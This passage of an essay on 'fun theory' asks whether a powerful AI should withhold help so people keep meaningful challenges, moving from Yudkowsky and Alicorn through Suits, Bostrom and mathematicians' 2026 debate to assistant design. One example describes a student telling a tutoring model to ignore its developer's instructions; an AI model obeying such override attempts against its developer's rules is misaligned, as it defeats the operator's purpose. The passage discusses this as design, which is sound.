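An AI that did value challenge would face the opposite problem, since almost any help it gave might take something away. In *Free to Optimize* (January 2009), Yudkowsky distinguishes two dangers. The AI might help so thoroughly that a person's choices no longer affect what happens to her, or she might rely on its help so completely that she stops trying. The AI could address the second danger by pretending that it wouldn't help, but he objects that people want to steer their own lives, not just believe they do.

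To examine the first danger, he imagines an AI whose goal is for someone to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that she will earn $999,750 on her own, so it gives her $250 and leaves. By one way of counting, she has earned 99.975% of the money. But if the AI had predicted that she would do nothing, it would have given her the whole million. Yudkowsky compares this to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory about a being that predicts people's choices and fills a box with money accordingly.

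The difference is easier to see if w is what she earns and F(w) is what she ends up with. For an AI that predicts perfectly and tops her up to the target,

F(w) = max(w, 1,000,000)

and for an AI that gives everyone a flat million,

F(w) = w + 1,000,000

Under the top-up policy, earning anything below a million doesn't change her total, while with the flat gift, every dollar she earns adds to it. The generous AI gives her 4,000 times as much and leaves her more control over her life.

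Yudkowsky worries that this makes her preference depend on the AI's private reasoning. If the second AI gave her the million because it wanted her to have exactly $1,999,750, it would be steering her again, even though it did the same thing. A commenter replied that it is enough to ask what the AI would have done if she had worked more or less. This solves the puzzle, because an AI aiming at an exact total would have adjusted its gift to keep F(w) constant. Her preference can therefore depend on how the AI's help would have changed with her effort, rather than on how it thinks.

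He proposes improving the rules of the world and leaving individual lives alone. He takes the idea from law, where courts follow earlier decisions partly so that people can predict the legal consequences of their actions and plan around them. Similarly, because people know that gravity has no exceptions, they learn how it works and design their aeroplanes accordingly instead of praying to it. *31 Laws of Fun* describes a world with better rules, where a hot stove might still cause a painful blister but a two-second lapse of attention could not leave anyone in a wheelchair.

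One reader doubted that such rules could be simple, because a world that forgives small lapses has to distinguish them from large ones. That may take an intelligence, and people would then be living under an alien mind after all. Yudkowsky replied that judges' reasoning is also complicated, but people can predict it because they reason in much the same way. Predictability is a sensible test for the rules, but his reply doesn't show that any set of rules would pass it. He offered the scheme only as one way of helping, which might not be the best.

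### Alicorn and the flute

By 2012, LessWrong readers had a summary of the whole series in 31 laws. In *Local Ordinances of Fun*, Alicorn (2012), a pseudonymous writer on the site, went through them one by one. She objected to some of them, especially those based on *Living By Your Own Strength* and *Harmful Options*, but not to the law drawn from *High Challenge*. This doesn't mean she supported it, since she warned readers not to take her silence about a law as approval.

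Alicorn gave the example of wanting to play a flute now but not learning to whittle until her seventeenth century of life. A world that made her whittle first would deny her the music for the sake of a skill she didn't yet care about. In the comments, a reader called SarahC said she rather liked the idea of living by her own strength, because feeling unskilled is so demoralising. Alicorn didn't want to stop anyone from doing that and objected only to enforcing it. She didn't want to spend fifty years eating bugs on an imitation savannah while she worked out how to fire pots.

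Alicorn called the withholding of available help "artificial difficulty". If an AI could get her out of trouble and chose not to, she would resent it as she had resented busywork at school. Nobody is to blame when nature fails to supply flutes, but people in a world run by an AI would know that someone had believed in certain laws of fun and built them into the AI. Each refusal to help would therefore be "known to be somebody's fault".

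Stable rules don't remove this complaint, because somebody would have chosen the improved rules, unlike gravity, which treats everybody alike and wasn't chosen by anyone. Alicorn also suspected that different people might do best under different rules. The replies to *In Praise of Boredom* had already given some evidence for this. Hanson had pointed out that plenty of people are happy to keep winning by the same method year after year, and another reader had contrasted people who can play *Mario Kart* thousands of times with those who need the latest *Final Fantasy*.

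Will Sawin joked that Alicorn should have to complete a singing quest to get her flute, then seriously suggested that the rules could be "adapted to individuals without being chosen by individuals". Someone who only wanted to play would receive a flute at the start and earn later rewards by playing. This would suit Alicorn better than the savannah, but it would abandon a good part of *Free to Optimize*, because fitting the rules to each person would again steer individual lives.

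Vladimir Nesov, another regular on the site, replied that she had mistaken the purpose of the series. He said it taught readers to notice what was wrong with proposed utopias and was not a list of rules for an AI to enforce. He argued that any short list would have faults like the ones she had found, and that programmers should instead give an AI "a way of figuring out what the rules should be", which would have to settle matters in far more detail than any verbal description of a good life.

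Yudkowsky's own words mostly support Nesov. *31 Laws of Fun* addresses authors and futurists, and when Hanson complained about reading "wish lists", Yudkowsky answered that he wanted to win back people who couldn't imagine a future they would enjoy, and to argue against religion. But Alicorn's connection with AI had a basis in *Free to Optimize*, which asks how a very powerful AI should help people and says it should respect their wish not to be steered too closely.

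### Asking what people would want

In 2004 Yudkowsky had already proposed a way to work out the rules, which he called coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. An AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought longer, where those wishes agree. In *Amputation of Destiny* he says the proposal "carefully avoids filling in any moral parameters not yet determined", so his own taste for challenge would get no special weight.

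This meets part of Alicorn's objection. If she would still want the flute after long reflection, CEV does not require the AI to make her whittle one just because Yudkowsky admires hunter-gatherers. But suppose the AI concludes that a wiser Alicorn would be glad to have made it herself. The actual Alicorn still has no flute and has to trust the AI's account of what she would think. She could still object to whoever decided that her extrapolated wishes should overrule her present ones, though no longer to whoever wrote a law of fun.

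People might also keep disagreeing however long they thought. CEV would then give the AI no common wish to act on, and somebody would have to decide what it does by default. Supplying flutes on request would please Alicorn, but it would open the corridor for people who wanted a world without one. She would be no better off if the AI supplied none. As a compromise, the AI could refuse help only to people who had asked to be refused, as a person trying to give up smoking might hand her cigarettes to a friend. But a child born into a community of such people would not have agreed to this.

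The amount of challenge CEV would protect therefore depends on how widely people would come to value challenge. A reader using the name Unknown predicted that most people would be happy with the results of CEV and that Yudkowsky would be horrified. Hanson agreed that Yudkowsky's intuitions about the future were unusual. Yudkowsky offered four possible explanations. He might have thought further towards a settled view than other people, or he might have made a mistake. He might be a "mutant" with different basic values, or he might have reached a consistent outlook that few others would ever share.

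These have different consequences for CEV. Extrapolation would bring other people round to his view if he was simply ahead of them, or bring him round to theirs if he was mistaken. In the remaining cases they would never agree, and an AI following CEV would have no mandate to preserve challenge for everyone. Another commenter asked whether such an AI would allow people to create the Culture. Under his own proposal, Yudkowsky could not have promised either answer.

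## 2024 to 2026: which challenges remain when machines can do the work

Even if an AI held back so that people could face challenges, it would need suitable problems to leave them. A superintelligence should immediately solve any problem that matters as much as cancer, but a problem that could wait for people to work on it without leaving anyone worse off starts to look like a game. In *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky doubts that playing "one really great video game after another" makes a life story, because the episodes are disconnected and have no lasting consequences. A reader replied that he seemed to assume nothing carries over from one virtual experience to the next, although players can discuss them, learn from them and compete in them. A chess champion's career forms a connected story, even if little outside chess depends on it.

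One of Yudkowsky's partial answers is in his advice to writers that life will never become "boringly easy" for characters who can make things difficult for each other. This also applies outside fiction. If two people both want to win the same race, no machine can satisfy them both without changing what they want. Rivalry could therefore outlast every other kind of difficulty, though few people would want it to be the main activity in a utopia.

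He also expects that when there are no victims left to rescue, people will care about friends and family, truth, freedom and shared projects, a theme of his essay *Higher Purpose*. Machines could take over some of these more easily than others. A friend wants a particular person's company, which a wittier machine could not replace. But a superintelligence could discover most truths sooner than people could and finish most shared projects, unless the point was for people to carry them out.

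### Suits and the unnecessary obstacle

In *High Challenge* Yudkowsky suspected that using games as a substitute for work involves "a wasted step". Bernard Suits had in effect replied thirty years earlier in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a dialogue whose hero is Aesop's grasshopper, which played all summer and stored no food. Suits's short definition of playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

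Golf illustrates the four parts of his full definition. A golfer aims at a state of affairs she can describe without mentioning golf, a ball in a hole. She uses only the means the rules permit. The rules forbid more efficient means, such as carrying the ball down the fairway and dropping it in. She accepts the rules just because they make the game possible.

Suits's definition makes a game a 4D valuation, one that depends on the route as well as the result. Let G be the set of end states with the ball in the hole, and R the set of histories in which the golfer gets it there by her own permitted strokes. She succeeds only if

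sₙ ∈ G and h ∈ R

A machine could achieve G in a second by putting the ball in the hole, but the history would then fall outside R. The golfer would not have played a round of golf, and she never much wanted the ball in the hole. The inefficiency is part of what she wants, so removing it doesn't help her.

Suits then imagines a utopia in which machines supply every good and people already know everything worth knowing. The Grasshopper argues that only games would be left. A man named Striver, tired of idleness, builds a house by hand although he could have one just by asking. Seeker, a scientist, works on questions whose answers are already in the computers and refuses to look them up. Carpentry and science have become games because both men choose not to use the easier method available to them.

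The Grasshopper considers this the ideal of existence, but at the end he fears that many people would not think life worth living if they found out that they were only playing, and that they might convince themselves that the world still needed handmade houses. Suits shows that no machine can play a person's game for her, but the difficulty is still serious, because a scientist who wanted to discover something may not be content with refusing to look up the answer.

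### When leisure loses its purpose too

The philosopher Nick Bostrom addresses the problem in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book written as a week of lectures by a fictional Bostrom. He assumes a "solved world", which has good institutions and technology close to its limits. The end of paid work is only the shallow part of the problem, because people could still exercise, study, shop and bring up children. But people do much of this for its results, and in a solved world there is a shortcut to each result. A drug could make people fit without exercise, and a machine that knew a shopper's tastes could choose furniture better than the shopper could.

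*David Udell's Shortform*, on LessWrong, applied the book's reasoning to learning. If a benevolent machine could painlessly put the knowledge into someone's head, studying in order to learn would be "just masochism". That is true for a person who wants only the knowledge, but not for Suits's Seeker, who wants to work it out.

Bostrom thinks several values survive when machines can do the work. Among them are pleasure and the quality of experience, such as absorbed attention to something beautiful. People can still do activities for their own sake. They can also adopt artificial purposes, which are goals that require them to make the effort themselves, as games do. Other purposes come from people's ties to each other and to traditions. For example, a rite may honour the dead only if a living person performs it, in which case a machine can't replace that person, however well it performs the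 rite.

A commenter on *High Challenge* mentioned a character in the Culture novels who waits on tables in a café, though machines could do it, because he likes the feeling of serving people. His purpose is social if his customers would be disappointed to get their coffee from a machine, and artificial if they don't care who brings it. A social purpose is a better answer to the dilemma than games are, because his effort matters to somebody else. But it is also more fragile, because the customers may stop caring and he cannot make them start again by trying harder.

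Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, worries less about this. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he called it a mistake to think that a task loses its meaning because an AI could do it better, since most people are not the best in the world at anything and don't seem much troubled by it. He enjoys getting better at a video game or cycling faster up a mountain, and he thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he argued that societies will have to separate people's sense of worth from the economic value they produce.

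Amodei is right that being outperformed is bearable, but Bostrom worries about being unnecessary. A faster cyclist doesn't get Amodei up the mountain, so his ride is as worthwhile as before. Amodei also expects people to keep spending years on very hard projects, as they now do in research or in founding companies, but these examples are weaker. A researcher usually wants the answer, and once a machine has published it, she can't keep looking for it in quite the same way.

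### Mathematicians lose some of their problems

Mathematicians faced this in 2026, when an OpenAI model solved the unit-distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. On 8 September the company announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. It showed that the solution for a three-dimensional flow under an outside force can "blow up", or break down within a finite time. In *Mathematics and AI*, the Oxford computer scientist Leslie Ann Goldberg (2026) reports that a single prompt can now solve some problems she had tried and failed to solve. She calls this an existential crisis, because mathematicians had never clearly stated their fundamental purpose.

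In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), released on 11 September, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, the solution of a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that answers produced in bulk will cut this process short. According to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), more than 7,200 people signed the statement within five days. Benjamin Collas had argued in August, in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), that theorems and proofs were always the residue of mathematical work, whose product was human understanding.

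This may sound like a defence of the journey against the destination. The terms 3D and 4D are Yudkowsky's, and the medallists do not use them, but they show that understanding is a destination as well. Let T stand for the important theorems that somebody or something has proved, and K for how well living people understand them. Someone who cares about both might score the world as

u(sₙ) = aT + bK

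This is still a 3D valuation, however large b is, because T and K both describe the state of things at one time. When only people proved theorems, T could hardly rise without K, so T was a reasonable proxy, but AI can raise T alone. If that is the only objection, anything that raises K will answer it, including an AI that explains proofs superbly.

In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, a response to an earlier statement of mathematicians' values, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers imagined that AI had solved a great many problems, that computers had checked the proofs, and that a language model could explain them in as much detail as anyone wanted. He acknowledged the obvious objection that much of the fun would be gone, because it comes from struggling with a problem for months or years and then solving it, which is extremely satisfying. But he hesitated to hold mathematics back for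 the pleasure of "a tiny fraction of the world's population".

The route can also matter because it produces understanding. When the medallists published their declaration, Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalled trying at about eleven to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no two positive cubes add up to a cube, and that the same holds for every higher power. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes, and then the differences between those:

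1, 8, 27, 64, 125
7, 19, 37, 61
12, 18, 24
6, 6

He noticed that repeatedly taking the differences between successive nth powers always ends in a row of the constant n!, which for cubes is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. He got no closer to proving Fermat's Last Theorem, but when difference sequences later came up in lessons, he understood them much better because he had found them himself.

So far this is a point about good teaching, and a tutor who produced the same understanding faster would be an improvement. Whether working it out has value of its own depends on whether the boy would have missed something if a machine had installed the understanding overnight. He really would have understood difference sequences, whereas a runner with an implanted memory of a race believes something false, so the case for the journey is harder to make in mathematics than in running. Anyone who thinks the boy would have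 missed something has a 4D preference. Yudkowsky seems to have one, since one of his 31 laws is that telling people truths they haven't yet figured out doesn't always help them.

The boy spent happy hours with the numbers, unaware that Euler had settled the case of cubes two centuries before. A child in a world where AI had solved everything could have spent them the same way, but could not realistically have dreamed of being first. Research differs from chess in this respect, because a conjecture can be proved for the first time only once, while people can go on playing chess after a computer has won.

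### Cancer again

András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician who says he fears for his own job, rejects any attempt to reserve problems for people. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he asks readers to imagine cancer researchers who could get a cure from AI within weeks but prefer the human process of running experiments. Yudkowsky used nearly the same example to show that sometimes only the result matters. Juhász then raises a dilemma very like the one *High Challenge* leaves open. If unsolved problems matter to the public, keeping AI away from them harms the public, and if they don't, people may ask why anyone should pay mathematicians to study them.

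The dilemma is a strong argument against a general ban on AI in mathematics, which is not part of the declaration, but a weaker one against reserving a small set of problems for people. Juhász points out that mathematicians' work on partial differential equations and other subjects has been used in cancer research, but that doesn't make every open problem urgent. Each day's delay in finding a cancer cure means more deaths, while the public might not notice a twenty-year wait for some theorem about abstract shapes. He compares defenders of slow mathematics to a coachman who insists that the point of travel is the scenery, but people still go walking for the scenery, and some paths are kept free of cars.

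A reserve would have other problems. Nobody can be sure in advance which theorems will be useful, and one person with an AI subscription could prove all the reserved ones in an afternoon. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), Najib Idrissi, who uses language models heavily in research, sees no good reason to let a machine prove "Lemma 3.2" but not "Theorem A". A mathematician might call the lemma drudgery and the theorem the challenge, but people disagree about that as much as *EverQuest* players did, and for a student the lemma may be the challenge.

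Other mathematicians welcome the results more warmly. Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, predicted in one of the two responses that the medallists' objections "will not age well". Finding longitude at sea was once a prize problem, and nobody regrets that satellites now do it. Nestor Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, agrees with the medallists that understanding is the aim, but thinks mathematicians should take communal pride when a model produces a new idea. Everyone in the field can share that pride, but sharing it does not give them anything to do.

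Gowers is most afraid that mathematical culture will die out. If AI removes people's motive to spend years becoming experts, the literature could grow enormously while hardly anyone understood it. He suggests giving most of the credit for an AI's proof to whoever digests it and explains it to others, rather than to whoever typed the prompt. Then he asks why an AI couldn't also write the ideal textbook for each reader. He thinks that people learning alone from such books would lose mathematics as a collective endeavour. In Bostrom's terms, that endeavour is a socially grounded purpose. It may be the most durable purpose mathematicians have, because an AI can explain a proof to all of them but isn't a colleague who needs their explanation.

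Understanding may never have been mathematicians' only goal. An essay in Boston Review observed that "earning one's living by playing" doesn't sound serious to outsiders, so mathematicians look for a more respectable name for what they seek, and often choose "understanding." *Why I didn't sign* acknowledges that some people, including Gowers, want understanding mainly in order to solve problems. According to *Math after AI* (2026), nobody would stay in the profession without finding the process satisfying. The public paid for results and understanding, while many mathematicians worked partly for the pleasure of the search, and until 2026 nobody had to say which mattered more.

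### When an assistant should hold back

Companies that make AI assistants have to answer a smaller version of this question whenever a user could either get an answer or learn to find it. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its assistant Claude to behave. The constitution allows reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude should then simply supply it. The situation is different if she has said she wants to improve her own skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is bad for her.

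This resembles coherent extrapolated volition for one person and one task, and it has the same weakness, since the AI must guess what she would think after reflection. But she can correct a wrong guess in her next message, whereas Alicorn had no similar way to change laws of fun built into the world. By default, the assistant should do the task for someone who wants the result and coach someone who wants the skill. It can ask when a request could mean either and the difference matters.

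OpenAI's counterpart is its Model Spec, which gives a large role to the developers who build products on its models. One example in the first version, from May 2024, is a tutor for a ninth-grade algebra class, which the developer has told never to give full solutions. When a student orders it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, OpenAI wants the model to keep offering hints. The student is in Alicorn's position, because help is available and somebody has decided to withhold it. The decision is easier to defend here, since the class has a purpose and the student can stop using the tutor when the lesson ends.

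There is also evidence that holding back help protects learning. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later unaided exam. A second version gave hints that teachers had helped to design. It raised practice scores by 127% and largely removed the harm, but its users did no better on the exam than students without a chatbot. The trial did not measure whether students' own effort made the work more worthwhile, so it supports coaching only for people who want the skill.

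In July 2025 OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT, which guides students with questions instead of giving them answers. Students can switch it off in the middle of a conversation, which respects their freedom but also leaves them an easy way out, like the corridor that Yudkowsky thought would spoil a game even for players who never used it. A student who feels that way would need someone to lock the setting for her, much as the developer did for the algebra class. Alicorn would have little reason to object, since the student would have asked for the lock herself.
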